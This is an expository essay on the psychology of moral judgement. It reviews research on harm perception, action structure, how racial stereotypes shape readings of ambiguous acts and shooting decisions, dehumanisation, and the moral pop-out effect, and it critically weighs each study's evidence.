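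Schein and Gray also think that acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong, and that acts that seem wrong come to seem harmful, which makes them seem worse still. They call this the dyadic loop and use it to explain why opposing political groups can move further apart.

When people read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried", they assume the man did something bad, even though "gish" isn't a word. In related experiments by Neil Hester, Keith Payne and Kurt Gray, people judged a nonsense action more harshly when it was done to someone ("John flurbed Mary"), when John did it intentionally and when Mary cried. The effect was stronger under time pressure. This shows that people can condemn an act because someone seems to have intended it and someone seems to have suffered, without knowing what the act was. But the wording may explain part of the result, because people rarely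 say that someone did a kind thing "intentionally", so the word itself suggests wrongdoing.

In four experiments, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) found that people's condemnation of harmful acts in moral dilemmas depended more on how unpleasant they found the action itself than on how they felt about the victim's suffering. In a fifth experiment, they varied the two separately, and both had large effects. So someone may recognise an assault partly because she knows what kind of act stabbing is, before she thinks about what it does to the victim.

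### Mikhail's action trees

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that to judge an event morally, people need a more detailed description of it than the dyad provides. In work published in 2007 and 2011, he compared moral knowledge to grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't state the rule, because they unconsciously work out its structure. Mikhail argues that people work out the structure of an action in a similar way, and that their moral judgements depend on it.

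He represents this structure as a tree. The bottom is a basic act, something the agent does directly with his body. The trunk runs from that act, through the things he does by means of it, up to his goal, and side effects branch off. If a man on a train swings his suitcase, hits a woman's arm and then takes a seat, the same movement fits two different trees.

| Part of the tree | He uses the suitcase to push past her | He hurries to put the suitcase on the rack |
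|---|---|---|
| End | Sits down | Sits down |
| Means to the end | Makes her step back | Clears the space in front of the seat |
| Means to that | Hits her with the suitcase | Gets the suitcase onto the rack |
| Basic act | Swings the suitcase | Swings the suitcase |
| Side effects | Bruises her arm | Hits her and bruises her arm |

In the first tree, hitting the woman is part of the trunk because it is how he gets the seat. In the second, it is on a branch because he would have sat down just as easily if he had missed her. If he knew he would probably hit her, his action still needs justifying, but if he couldn't have known she was there, it was an accident.

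To build such a tree, an observer has to put the events in order, work out what caused what and identify which results were good or bad. Mikhail thinks she then infers the agent's intentions, and assumes he was aiming for the good results unless she has evidence otherwise. Finally, she applies rules much like those of criminal law, such as the rule against battery (deliberately hitting someone without their consent). Vision may provide much of the information for the early steps. But to know that the man hit the woman in order to sit down, the observer needs to understand how people compete for seats.

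The main evidence comes from cases in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In a large online study that Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others published in 2007, 85 per cent of participants thought it permissible for a passenger to turn the train onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Only 12 per cent thought it permissible to push a heavy man in front of the train. These cases differ in several ways, including whether the agent touches anyone, so the researchers also used two more similar cases. In both, the side track looped back towards the five people, and a man stood on it. Turning the train seemed permissible to 56 per cent of participants when the man's body would stop it, and to 72 per cent when a heavy object behind him would stop it and his death was a side effect.

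People therefore seem to care whether a death is a means or a side effect, even when the agent, the movement and the number of victims stay the same. But the difference is only 16 percentage points, compared with 73 between the first two cases, so the death's position in the tree can't explain most of that larger gap.

Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that the structure isn't specifically moral. If John rolls a ball at some pins and Jane merely lets a ball roll into them, people may think John caused the pins to fall more than Jane did, although nothing moral is at stake. They found that the distinction between acts and omissions affects moral judgement mainly through judgements about causes, and the distinction between means and side effects mainly through judgements about intentions. If that is right, people don't need a separate moral grammar to build Mikhail's trees. It would also help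 explain why omissions are easy to overlook, since Joan's silence about the gearbox looks less like a cause of Ben's bad purchase than a lie would.

Gray and colleagues think mind perception has to come before the computations Mikhail describes, because observers only ask about intentions once they think something has a mind. This seems right, but Mikhail's theory is still needed to explain finer differences between cases that all have an agent and a victim. The two accounts disagree more clearly about acts that seem to have no victim.

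### Are there harmless wrongs?

In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many people say this is wrong because of the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. They still call it wrong when an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

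He, Jesse Graham and others later developed moral foundations theory, which holds that people have several distinct moral sensitivities. The original list was harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Researchers now use these categories widely, even as labels for training AI models. If the theory is right, someone who hears about Mark and Julie can immediately find their behaviour wrong as a violation of purity, and then bring up birth defects to try to justify that reaction.

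Gray's group replies that people don't really accept that the act is harmless. Participants might still sense harm after agreeing that there is none, just as a visitor on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon can know she is safe and still be afraid of falling. A 2019 study by Matthew Stanley and colleagues supports part of this reply. Participants' estimates of how likely such acts were to cause harm strongly predicted how wrong they thought the acts were. Drawing attention to harms that could have happened but didn't made their judgements more severe.

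Gray, Schein and Ward reported in 2014 that people see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs even under time pressure, when they have little chance to invent a justification. This is evidence against the view that people always think of such victims after judging the act wrong. However, "harmful" can mean little more than "bad" in ordinary speech, and quick answers don't show which sense participants had in mind.

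Gray's group also points out that when people name an example of something morally wrong, over 90 per cent choose a harmful act such as murder or abuse. Similarly, most people asked to name a bird would choose a robin rather than a penguin, though both are birds. The result shows that harm is typical of wrongs, which moral foundations theorists accept, but not that every wrong involves harm.

Those theorists object that someone who already disapproves of an act has a motive to believe that it hurts people. Schein and Gray agree that this happens, since it is half of their dyadic loop, but it means that a correlation between judgements of harm and wrongness can't show which came first. Another objection is that if harm can include damage to souls, families and the social order, it is hard to imagine a moral belief that would count against the theory. The theory could still fail if changing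 how harmful an act seems made no difference to how wrong it seems. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported something close to this in 2016. Of the Americans in their survey who opposed genetically modified food, 71 per cent said they would want it banned whatever the risks and benefits. People may not mean this literally, so an experiment that changed their beliefs about the risks would be a better test.

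Research on intentions creates a different problem for the dyad. Young and Rebecca Saxe found in 2011 that people give less weight to an agent's intentions when judging acts like incest than when judging acts that physically harm someone. Ignorance reduces blame less for a couple who had no idea they were siblings than for someone who poisons a friend by accident. If both judgements came from the same template, intentions should presumably matter about equally in each.

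Each side's account may fail to fit some cases. In *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions*, Uhlmann and Zhu argue that gut reactions to harmless but offensive acts can come from what the acts suggest about a person's character. Someone who learns that a neighbour enjoys mutilating dead chickens may worry about the neighbour without thinking that the chickens suffer or that he has defiled anything. Gray and colleagues treat judgements of character as another form of mind perception. This is plausible, but a person's mind can be worrying even when there is no victim.

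Both camps have since refined their positions but still disagree about the central question. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others published a new questionnaire, tested in 19 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so the theory now has six foundations. In a 2025 review, Kurt Gray and Samuel Pratt again argued that all such values depend on perceived harm, and that cultures and political groups differ mainly in what they see as harmful. They see the foundations as more like genres of music than separate mechanisms. A questionnaire can't easily settle the disagreement, because people's answers about loyalty and purity could form distinct patterns even if they recognise violations of both in the same way.

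The role of intention is also unsettled. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes how the weight people give to an agent's mental states varies with the kind of judgement, their relationship to the people involved and their society. In a 2016 study of ten societies, Clark Barrett and colleagues found that people in some societies excused accidents more than people in others. In some of the smaller societies, participants judged certain deliberate and accidental offences almost alike. Someone who grew up there might see at once who caused the damage and who suffered it, but have less reason to look for signs of what the agent meant to do.

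## How social categories change what an act looks like

An observer who can't tell what someone meant to do may rely on what kind of person he appears to be. In *Theorizing Moral Cognition*, Luft (2020) criticises leading theories of moral judgement for neglecting this, although the people in their test stories usually have a race, a sex and other social characteristics. If social categories affect how people interpret actions, two observers could disagree about whether a shove was wrong because one saw an attack and the other saw a joke.

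### The ambiguous shove

Birt Duncan published the best-known experiment on this in 1976, in *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence*. White American undergraduates watched what they thought was a live discussion in another room. It was a recording in which two men disagree and one finally shoves the other. The students had to classify the shove, choosing from options that included "playing around" and "violent behavior".

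| Who shoved whom | Students who called it violent |
|---|---|
| A Black man shoved a White man | 75% |
| A Black man shoved a Black man | 69% |
| A White man shoved a Black man | 17% |
| A White man shoved a White man | 13% |

The race of the man who was shoved made little difference. The students also tended to explain a Black man's shove by his character and a White man's by the situation, so they were more likely to excuse the White man.

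Different actors performed the shoves, and one may have pushed harder than another. Sagar and Schofield, in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions* (1980), largely avoided this problem by using drawings. They showed 40 Black and 40 White sixth-grade boys ambiguous acts, such as one boy bumping into another in a corridor. Both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when the boy responsible was Black.

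The Black boys in the American study judged members of their own group more harshly, apparently because they had learned the same stereotype as their White classmates. Loyalty to one's own group can't explain that result, though it may explain others. Hunter, Stringer and Watson (1991), in *Intergroup Violence and Intergroup Attributions*, studied 26 Catholics and 21 Protestants in Northern Ireland and found that each side attributed the other's violence to character and its own to circumstances.

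Both shove studies are old and fairly small, and both recorded only which words or ratings people chose. A student who wasn't sure what he had seen might have guessed "violent" because of the stereotype, even if the stereotype hadn't changed how the shove looked to him.

### How a network settles on a reading

In 1996, the psychologist Ziva Kunda and the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed a model of how a social category could change what an act looks like. Thagard and Kunda (1997), in *Making Sense of People*, explain it using the example of an ambiguous push. Each concept is a node in a network. Excitatory links join concepts that go together, such as "aggressive" and "violent push", so that activity in one raises activity in the other. Inhibitory links join concepts that conflict, such as "violent push" and "jovial shove", so that each suppresses the other. The nodes for what the observer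 has directly observed, including the push and the pusher's race, receive a strong, constant input.

All the nodes then update at once, over and over, until their activations stop changing. The observer accepts the concepts that end above a threshold, usually zero, and rejects the rest. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give a typical rule for each update. First, add up the input to a node:

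- net input = the sum, over all linked nodes, of (weight of the link × activation of the linked node)

Then calculate the node's new activation:

- if the net input is positive: new = old × (1 − *d*) + net × (max − old)
- otherwise: new = old × (1 − *d*) + net × (old − min)

Here *d* is the rate at which activation decays, typically 0.05, and max and min are the limits of activation, 1 and −1. The closer a node's activation is to a limit, the less further input in that direction changes it.

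Suppose Joan sees one young man push another on a station platform. In the invented weights below, "playful" starts slightly more likely than "violent" because most pushes between young men who know each other are play.

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| Push – violent | +0.2 |
| Push – playful | +0.3 |
| Violent – playful | −0.3 |
| Aggressive – violent | +0.2 |
| Aggressive – playful | −0.2 |
| Pusher's category – aggressive | +0.4 if Joan has a stereotype of that group as aggressive, 0 if not |

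For simplicity, the push and the category stay at 1 throughout, and "aggressive", "violent" and "playful" start at 0.01. In the first cycle, the net input to "violent" is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.199, so its activation becomes 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.199 × 0.99, or about 0.21. By the same method, "playful" rises to 0.30. These two figures are the same whatever the pusher's category, but "aggressive" rises to 0.41 if there is a stereotype and stays at 0.01 if there isn't. This difference affects the other nodes from the second cycle on.

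| Cycle | Stereotype: violent | Stereotype: playful | No stereotype: violent | No stereotype: playful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.86 | −0.23 | −0.17 | 0.85 |
| Settled | 0.93 | −0.77 | −0.84 | 0.94 |

So the same push looks violent to Joan in one case and playful in the other. She never consciously infers the man's intentions from his race, and her impression is clear even though the push was ambiguous.

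Each outcome is also the most coherent reading available, by Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition. An excitatory link is satisfied if the observer accepts both concepts or rejects both, and an inhibitory link if she accepts one and rejects the other. The most coherent reading is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight, ignoring minus signs. With the stereotype, the violent reading scores 1.3 and the best playful reading 1.0. Without it, the violent reading scores 0.9 and the playful one 1.0. In larger networks, the process can settle on a reading that is better than any similar one but not the best overall.

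Other evidence can outweigh the category if Joan notices it. Suppose she sees that both men are laughing, and laughter is linked to "playful" at +0.2 and to "violent" at −0.2. Even with the stereotype, she would now see the push as playful, with "playful" ending at 0.93 and "violent" at −0.77. But "aggressive" would still end at 0.55, so she would think that an aggressive man was playing.

Two earlier models, by Marilynn Brewer and by Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg, assume that people start with a stereotype and consider details about the individual only if they are motivated to or if the stereotype doesn't fit. In Kunda and Thagard's model, a stereotype is one piece of information among others, and all of them shape the impression at the same time. People stereotype construction workers as more aggressive than accountants. After learning that a particular construction worker and a particular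 accountant had each failed to react to an insult, participants rated the two as equally unaggressive, but still thought the construction worker more likely to punch someone or swear. Kunda and Thagard argue that their model explains this result because the behaviour suppressed the trait "aggressive" but left other associations, such as social class, in place.

The model fits the boys' ratings less well. In the network, race changes how the push looks by making the pusher seem aggressive, so race should also affect ratings of the boy. Sagar and Schofield found that ratings of the boys' personal characteristics generally depended on how each boy had behaved rather than on stereotypes. Adding a direct link from the category to "violent push" would solve the problem, but being able to add links so easily is a weakness of the approach. Kunda and Thagard's program reproduced most of the findings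 they considered, yet researchers choose the links and weights, so reproducing a known result is much weaker evidence than predicting a new one. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, have since used similar networks to explain a wide range of biases, which makes it more important to measure the weights independently.

The model also covers only fast, largely automatic impressions. Joan could still stop and ask herself whether she would have thought the same of a different man.

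### From a face to a category

Kunda and Thagard's network takes the pusher's race as given. Freeman and Ambady's *A Dynamic Interactive Theory of Person Construal* (2011) models the earlier step, in which the observer assigns him to a category. Its network has four levels: cues from the face, body and voice; categories such as sex, race, age and emotion; stereotypes; and "higher-order" states such as the observer's motives and current task. Its update rule is much like the one above, with random noise added, so the same face won't always produce exactly the same result.

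Most of the links run in both directions. In one of their networks, a male face activates "male", which activates "aggressive", which slightly activates "Black", because American stereotypes associate both groups with aggression. A stereotype can therefore influence which category the observer chooses. Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen found a similar effect in 2004. People who scored higher on a test of implicit prejudice were more likely to class racially ambiguous faces as Black if the faces looked angry, but not if they looked happy. So someone who reads a push as hostile may also be more likely to see the pusher as Black.

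Categorising a person takes time. When people sort faces by moving a computer mouse to one of two labels, such as "male" and "female", their hands drift towards the wrong label if a face has some features of the other sex. Freeman and Ambady take this to show that both categories are partly active for a few hundred milliseconds before the person settles on one. The drift is good evidence of competition, but part of that competition could be between two hand movements rather than two ways of seeing the face.

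### Weapons and the decision to shoot

Keith Payne's weapon identification task, published in 2001, comes closer to testing what people see. A Black or White face appeared, followed by a gun or a hand tool, each for 200 milliseconds. Participants were supposed to ignore the face and identify the object. When they could take their time, they identified guns faster after Black faces, but race didn't affect their accuracy. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook about 37 per cent of the tools for guns after a Black face and about 31 per cent after a White face.

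Payne separated two influences on these answers. Let *C* be the probability that the object itself controls the answer, and *B* the probability of saying "gun" when it doesn't. Then:

- probability of saying "gun" to a gun = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *B*
- probability of saying "gun" to a tool = (1 − *C*) × *B*

For example, someone who says "gun" to 80 per cent of guns and 40 per cent of tools has a *C* of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and a *B* of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Payne found that the race of the face affected *B* but not *C*, while time pressure reduced *C*. This suggests that people could tell guns from tools equally well after either kind of face, but favoured "gun" after a Black face when they failed to use what they had seen.

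A study he published with Yujiro Shimizu and Larry Jacoby in 2005 supports this. Participants gave a rushed answer and then a second one at their own pace. The racial bias largely disappeared from the second answers, and people generally knew when their first answer had been wrong. If the wrench had looked like a gun to them, they should have repeated the mistake.

John Correll and colleagues' shooter task (2002) makes the decision more like one a police officer might face. Twenty young men, ten Black and ten White, appear against ordinary backgrounds, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. The player presses one button to shoot and another not to. With 850 milliseconds to respond, players were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide against shooting an unarmed man if he was White. With only 630 milliseconds, the bias appeared in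 their mistakes instead. Players were equally good at telling guns from other objects whatever the man's race, but they needed less evidence before they shot a Black man.

Jessica Witt and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that this kind of analysis can't show whether race changed how the objects looked to players or only how players responded. If every object looked slightly more like a gun in a Black man's hand, players would still distinguish guns from phones equally well, but they would say "gun" more often. In 2018, Timothy Pleskac, Joseph Cesario and David Johnson modelled decisions as a gradual build-up of evidence. They found that race mainly affected how quickly evidence built up in favour of shooting, rather than how inclined people were to shoot before they looked. This doesn't show that phones looked like guns, since players may have treated the man's race itself as evidence.

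The effects are also small. In 2015, Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of shooting decisions. People shot armed Black targets faster than armed white ones, took longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets, and needed less evidence to shoot Black targets, but each average difference was between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

Police officers don't always behave like students. Correll and colleagues reported in 2007 that officers' reaction times showed racial bias similar to the public's, but that officers needed about as much evidence to shoot a Black target as a White one. In a 2016 study by Lois James and colleagues, 80 officers faced life-size videos of suspects in realistic simulators. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. They may have been thinking about how a mistaken shooting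 would look. They might do that on the street too, but perhaps less than when researchers are watching.

Cesario argued in 2022 that such laboratory tasks leave out most of what officers normally know, such as what the dispatcher told them and how the suspect has behaved. With so little other information, people may rely on race more than they would outside the laboratory. This is a good reason not to use the size of the laboratory effect to explain national statistics on shootings. But officers sometimes have very little information too, and a dispatcher's report can itself reflect a caller's stereotype.

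Police records can't easily settle the matter either. In 2019, the economist Roland Fryer reported that American police were over 50 per cent more likely to use lesser force, such as handcuffing or pushing, on Black and Hispanic people than on White people. He found no racial difference in shootings. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo replied that police records include only people the police have stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, comparing those who were stopped can hide discrimination.

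### Age and innocence

People usually excuse more in a child than in an adult, so mistaking someone's age can also change what he seems to have done. In 2014, Phillip Goff and colleagues asked American students, most of them White women, how innocent children of different ages are. The students rated Black children as innocent as other children of the same age up to nine, but less innocent from ten onwards.

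In another study, by Goff and colleagues, students estimated the ages of boys aged 10 to 17 from photographs shown next to descriptions of crimes. They overestimated the ages of Black boys linked to serious crimes by about 4.5 years on average, which would make a 13-year-old seem almost an adult. Police officers in the study made similar errors.

The innocence ratings concern groups, so they measure beliefs rather than what anyone noticed about a particular child. The age estimates come closer to measuring perception, but they depend on which photographs the researchers chose, and people are generally worse at judging the ages of faces from other racial groups. Participants had also read about a crime, which may have led them to infer that the boy was older. A more informative study would show the same faces without describing a crime, include many Black participants, and test whether the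 age estimates predict how people interpret an ambiguous act.

The idea that bias begins at about ten also conflicts with later evidence. In 2016, Andrew Todd, Kelsey Thiem and Rebecca Neel used the weapon identification task with the faces of five-year-old boys. Participants identified guns more easily after Black boys' faces than after White boys' faces, and the effect was about as large as with men's faces. People may say that all five-year-olds are innocent and still associate Black boys of that age with weapons.

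### Do people see stigmatised groups as less human?

Some researchers think social categories can even affect whether an observer thinks about a person's mind at all. If seeing someone as a victim requires thinking about their mind, a passer-by who doesn't think about a homeless man's mind may not notice that he is suffering.

Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske looked for evidence of this in the brain in 2006. Ten students in a brain scanner looked at photographs of people from different social groups, and another 12 looked at photographs of objects. The researchers focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, which is usually active when people think about others' minds. It responded significantly to groups that people typically admire, envy or pity, but not to homeless people or drug addicts, who typically arouse disgust. Harris and Fiske interpreted this as a sign that the students were dehumanising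 those two groups.

With so few participants, the lack of a significant response is weak evidence that the area didn't respond. The same area is also active when people think about themselves or about what they value, so low activity could mean several things. In a 2007 follow-up, Harris and Fiske asked participants whether the person in the photograph would like a particular vegetable. The area then responded to the stigmatised groups too. If the original finding is real, it seems to reflect a lack of attention that a simple question can correct, rather than a fixed belief that these people have no minds.

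The psychologist Harriet Over challenged dehumanization research more broadly in her 2021 paper "Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis". She points out that people also compare friends and members of their own group to animals, often affectionately. Propaganda that calls a group vermin also tends to call its members criminals, traitors and schemers, terms that apply only to humans. And people often attribute complex thoughts and feelings to groups they hate, such as spite or a long-held plan for revenge.

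Over also argues that some experiments confuse denying people human qualities with disliking them. Many of the traits researchers classify as distinctively human are desirable, so someone who dislikes a group will attribute fewer of them to it. In 2021, Florence Enock, Over and colleagues included undesirable human traits as well, such as arrogance. Participants thought the desirable traits were more typical of their own group and the undesirable ones more typical of the other group, which looks like ordinary prejudice.

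Jeroen Vaes, Maria Paola Paladino and Nick Haslam replied that dehumanisation can be partial. A person can recognise that refugees are human and can make plans, but still think they are less capable of grief or refined feeling. The clarification is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test because almost any unflattering description leaves out some human quality.

The two views predict different errors. An observer who overlooks a man's mind should miss his suffering, while one who attributes spite or cunning to him should see hostile intentions where there are none. These errors could affect different groups, or the same group in different settings. The shove studies support the second prediction, and there is much less direct evidence for the first.

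### Shared schemas

Psychologists usually treat a schema as something in one person's mind. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that the schemas that matter most for injustice are also social. She draws on the sociologist William Sewell, who described social structures as made up of schemas and resources. In this sense, a schema is a set of meanings and assumptions that members of a community share and use to coordinate. Each person learns a version of it, but no single person can change what it means to everyone else.

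Haslanger (2007) describes a seventh-grade girl who wants to wear a crop-top because the girls at her school agree that crop-tops are cute and that girls who don't wear them are dorks. Her parents tell her that crop-tops aren't cute. By the school's standards the parents seem to be wrong, because what counts as cute there depends on the pupils' shared views. Haslanger thinks the parents should criticise the standard, which encourages girls to value themselves for how they look. If they persuade only their daughter, her classmates could see her as a dork.

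Acting on a schema can change resources in ways that make the schema look true. Suppose taxi drivers assume that Black passengers are a risk and therefore avoid certain districts. Residents of those districts will stop waiting for taxis, drivers who go there will find few passengers, and it will seem like common sense that the trip isn't worthwhile. Lincoln similarly argues that growing up under oppression can leave people unable to perceive moral reasons in what they are experiencing.

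Some of the experiments fit Haslanger's account well. Black and White boys rated the ambiguous acts similarly. In Correll and colleagues' studies, Black and White players showed similar bias, and the size of their bias was related to how strongly they thought American culture portrays Black people as dangerous, but not to their own reported prejudice. If the problem lay only in the attitudes of prejudiced individuals, we wouldn't expect these results. Thagard and Kunda also say that people learn the links between concepts partly through cultural transmission, so many observers could end up giving those links similar weights without having met the people concerned.

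Evidence from tests of implicit bias is harder to interpret. Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argued in 2017 that implicit bias is more a feature of places than of people. One person's score can change a lot within weeks, but the averages for cities and countries are fairly stable. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in 2020 that averaging many unreliable measurements always produces a more stable number, so we would expect this pattern if bias were a lasting personal trait that the tests measure badly.

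A shared schema can't fully explain what people notice, because people from the same community notice different things. Haslanger can reply that most people belong to several communities, and that people harmed by a schema have more reason to question it. Two people can also know the same stereotype but differ in how readily it comes to mind (its chronic accessibility).

If Haslanger is right, changing individuals one at a time should have limited effects, since the surrounding culture will keep teaching them the same associations. In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine brief exercises for reducing implicit racial bias on more than 6,000 people. All nine reduced bias immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. This fits Haslanger's view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a few minutes of practice can't undo years of learning. To distinguish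 the two explanations, researchers would need to give people much longer training, then compare those who return to the same surroundings with those whose surroundings change too.

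## How quickly and automatically moral content is detected

In Payne's weapon task, a brief glimpse of a face affected what people said about the next picture. Moral content might affect people just as fast. If so, Joan could begin to notice the woman's distress before thinking about it.

Researchers who study these first moments often call their findings "moral perception", but those findings could show any of three things. Joan's brain might respond differently to moral content within a few hundred milliseconds (early detection). Moral content might draw her attention even when she is busy with something else (automatic attention). Or it might change her visual experience, making the woman's strained face look clearer to her. Her brain could respond early to the woman's distress without her attending to it or seeing the face more clearly.

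### The moral pop-out effect

The best-known evidence comes from a word task that the psychologists Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel published in 2014. A string of letters appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and then a row of ampersands replaces it so that participants can't keep reading it. Participants press one key if they think the string was a word and another if they think it wasn't. Some of the words are moral, such as "kill", "should" and "just", and others are not, such as "die", "could" and "even". The two lists match in word length and how common the words are.

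Participants correctly identified the moral words more often than the non-moral ones, a result now known as the moral pop-out effect. It appeared only when the letter strings were shown for about 40 to 60 milliseconds, long enough for people to identify some of the words but not all. Differences in how pleasant, extreme or emotionally arousing the words were didn't explain it. The name is slightly misleading, because participants see one string at a time and no word has to stand out from others around it.

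Hungry people are more likely to detect words for food, and people who want to see justice done might be more likely to detect moral words. Gantman and Van Bavel, in *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), tested this by satisfying that wish for only some participants. In their first experiment, 79 students at New York University spent a minute looking at a poster of 11 men wanted for murder. For half of the students, the word "arrested" ran across eight of the faces, and for the rest, only two. The students then did the word task, with each string on the screen for 40 milliseconds. Across both groups, they detected 63 per cent of the moral words and 58 per cent of the others.

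In the second experiment, 85 students read a fake newspaper article about a homeless man who rescued a woman from a mugger. The mugger stabbed the man, and people walked past his body for hours. The last line said either that the police had caught the killer or that he was still free. This time the strings stayed on for between 20 and 100 milliseconds. The table gives this experiment's results at 40 to 60 milliseconds, where the effect appeared.

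| What students had learned | Moral words detected | Other words detected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the wanted men were still free | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Most of the wanted men were under arrest | 65% | 62% | 3 points |
| The killer was still free | 79% | 69% | 10 points |
| The police had caught the killer | 71% | 66% | 5 points |

In both experiments, the advantage for moral words was smaller after justice had been done. Students detected fewer moral words only in the second experiment. In the first, they detected slightly more moral words, but the advantage shrank because they improved even more on the other words.

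The effect of justice is also statistically fragile. In the first experiment, Gantman and Van Bavel analysed data from 39 students, decided the sample was too small and added 40 more. They reported this openly, but testing a result halfway and again at the end raises the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent, and this result only just reached the usual threshold for significance. In the second experiment, the test of whether justice mattered specifically at the intermediate durations narrowly missed that threshold. The basic difference between moral and other words is much more secure, and critics of the research have replicated it with a longer list of words.

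### Pyjamas and stilettos

Those critics were the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who doubted that the effect had anything to do with morality. In *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas* (2015), they ran the same kind of task with words about fashion, such as "pajamas" and "stiletto". People detected these more often than unrelated words, and the same happened with words about transport, such as "car" and "passenger". Human vision is unlikely to give special treatment to fashion or transport, so these results suggest that the original effect may not depend on morality either.

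Firestone and Scholl think the explanation is semantic priming, a well-established effect in which seeing a word such as "doctor" makes a related word such as "nurse" easier to recognize. The moral words in the original task included "illegal", "law", "justice", "guilty" and "jail", which are more closely related to one another than the other words, such as "limited", "steel", "tired" and "house". Seeing "law" may therefore partly activate "guilty" in memory before it appears.

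*Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) uses this case in a wider argument against cognitive penetration, the influence of beliefs, desires or fears on perceptual experience itself. To recognise a word, a person has to see the letters and match them to something in memory. A task that measures only recognition can't show which of these steps became easier. If only the matching became easier, the moral words looked no clearer than the others.

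Their experiments show that a category can pop out without being morally important. They don't show that priming causes the effect for moral words, since two categories could produce similar results for different reasons. A direct test would compare moral words with non-moral words that are just as closely related to each other. Researchers could also show each participant a single moral word among many unrelated ones.

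Gantman and Van Bavel accept that meaning must play some part, because otherwise nobody could recognise "kill" as a word. Their best reply is that relations between the words can't explain why the poster or the article changed the size of the effect, since everyone did the same word task afterwards. The wording of the materials also supports their reply. Students in the "justice" groups saw "arrested" eight times rather than twice, or read about a killer held in prison without bail. If such words primed the moral words, the pop-out effect should have been larger in these groups, but it was smaller.

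This reply depends on the fragile results about justice. Even if those results are right, a motive can affect memory as well as vision. An unsolved murder could keep students thinking about crime, which would make words about crime easier to retrieve.

Priming by earlier moral words also can't affect the first trial, because none have appeared yet. Gantman and Van Bavel report that the effect was already present on that trial among students who had seen the poster with few arrests. But about half the strings weren't words, so perhaps only ten students in each group saw a moral word on their first trial. Their result for the first trial is an estimate from a trend across all the trials. If priming builds up over the first few trials and then levels off, this estimate would hardly reflect the change.

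Gantman and Van Bavel also argue that if moral words were merely easier to retrieve, people should detect them more often than other words no matter how long they stayed on the screen. This doesn't follow, because on Higgins's account of accessibility, having a word ready in memory should help most when the eyes supply some of the information but not enough. Students identified only 36 per cent of the words shown for 20 to 30 milliseconds, and 90 per cent of those shown for 70 to 100 milliseconds, which left little room for improvement. Gantman and Van Bavel concede that their method can't fully separate detection from accessibility.

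People seem to need slightly less visual information to recognise moral words, at least when the words appear in a list with many similar words. To find out whether the letters in moral words look different, researchers would have to measure how visible the letters are without asking anyone to recognise a word. For instance, they could make one letter slightly fainter than the rest and ask people which one it was.

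### The timing of brain responses

An event-related potential is the average electrical response recorded at the scalp to repeated events of the same kind, such as words appearing on a screen. It can show, to within milliseconds, when the brain's responses to two kinds of event begin to differ, but not what the difference means.

Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues (2020), in *The time course of moral perception*, recorded these responses during the word task. Responses to words and non-words began to differ about 200 milliseconds after the letters appeared. Responses to moral words and other words began to differ about 100 milliseconds later, and differences in emotional arousal didn't account for this. Gantman and colleagues suggest that moral content gains priority after people first take in the word but before later stages of memory and preparation for action.

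The brain had started to separate words from non-words before it showed any sign of registering moral content, which counts against the idea that moral meaning first makes the letters easier to see. The result fits an effect on recognition quite well, but it can't rule out priming, because recognising a word already involves memory.

Some people may respond to moral content earlier than others. Yang, Luo and Zhang (2017), in *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, showed Chinese participants a stream of scrambled characters with an occasional readable phrase, each for 250 milliseconds. The phrases described something immoral ("eating a person"), something merely disgusting ("eating rotten meat") or something neutral ("eating spaghetti"). Participants were only looking for place names, so they had no reason to think about right and wrong.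 Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire that included questions about how much harm and care mattered to them.

Yang and colleagues measured the response between 160 and 360 milliseconds. Across all 27 participants, it was larger for immoral and disgusting phrases than for neutral ones, with no difference between the immoral and disgusting phrases. They then dropped one outlier and divided the rest into 14 people more concerned about harm and 12 less concerned. Only the immoral phrases produced a larger response than the neutral ones in the more concerned group, and only the disgusting phrases did in the less concerned group.

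This is what we'd expect if people who often think about suffering have more accessible concepts of harm, and it resembles the findings on justice sensitivity. The immoral and disgusting phrases were equally unpleasant and arousing, which is a better control than most such studies have. But the correlation between concern about harm and the brain response was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Splitting a small group at the middle score can also make a weak relationship look like a difference between two kinds of people. The study justifies running a larger one, but is weak evidence on its own.

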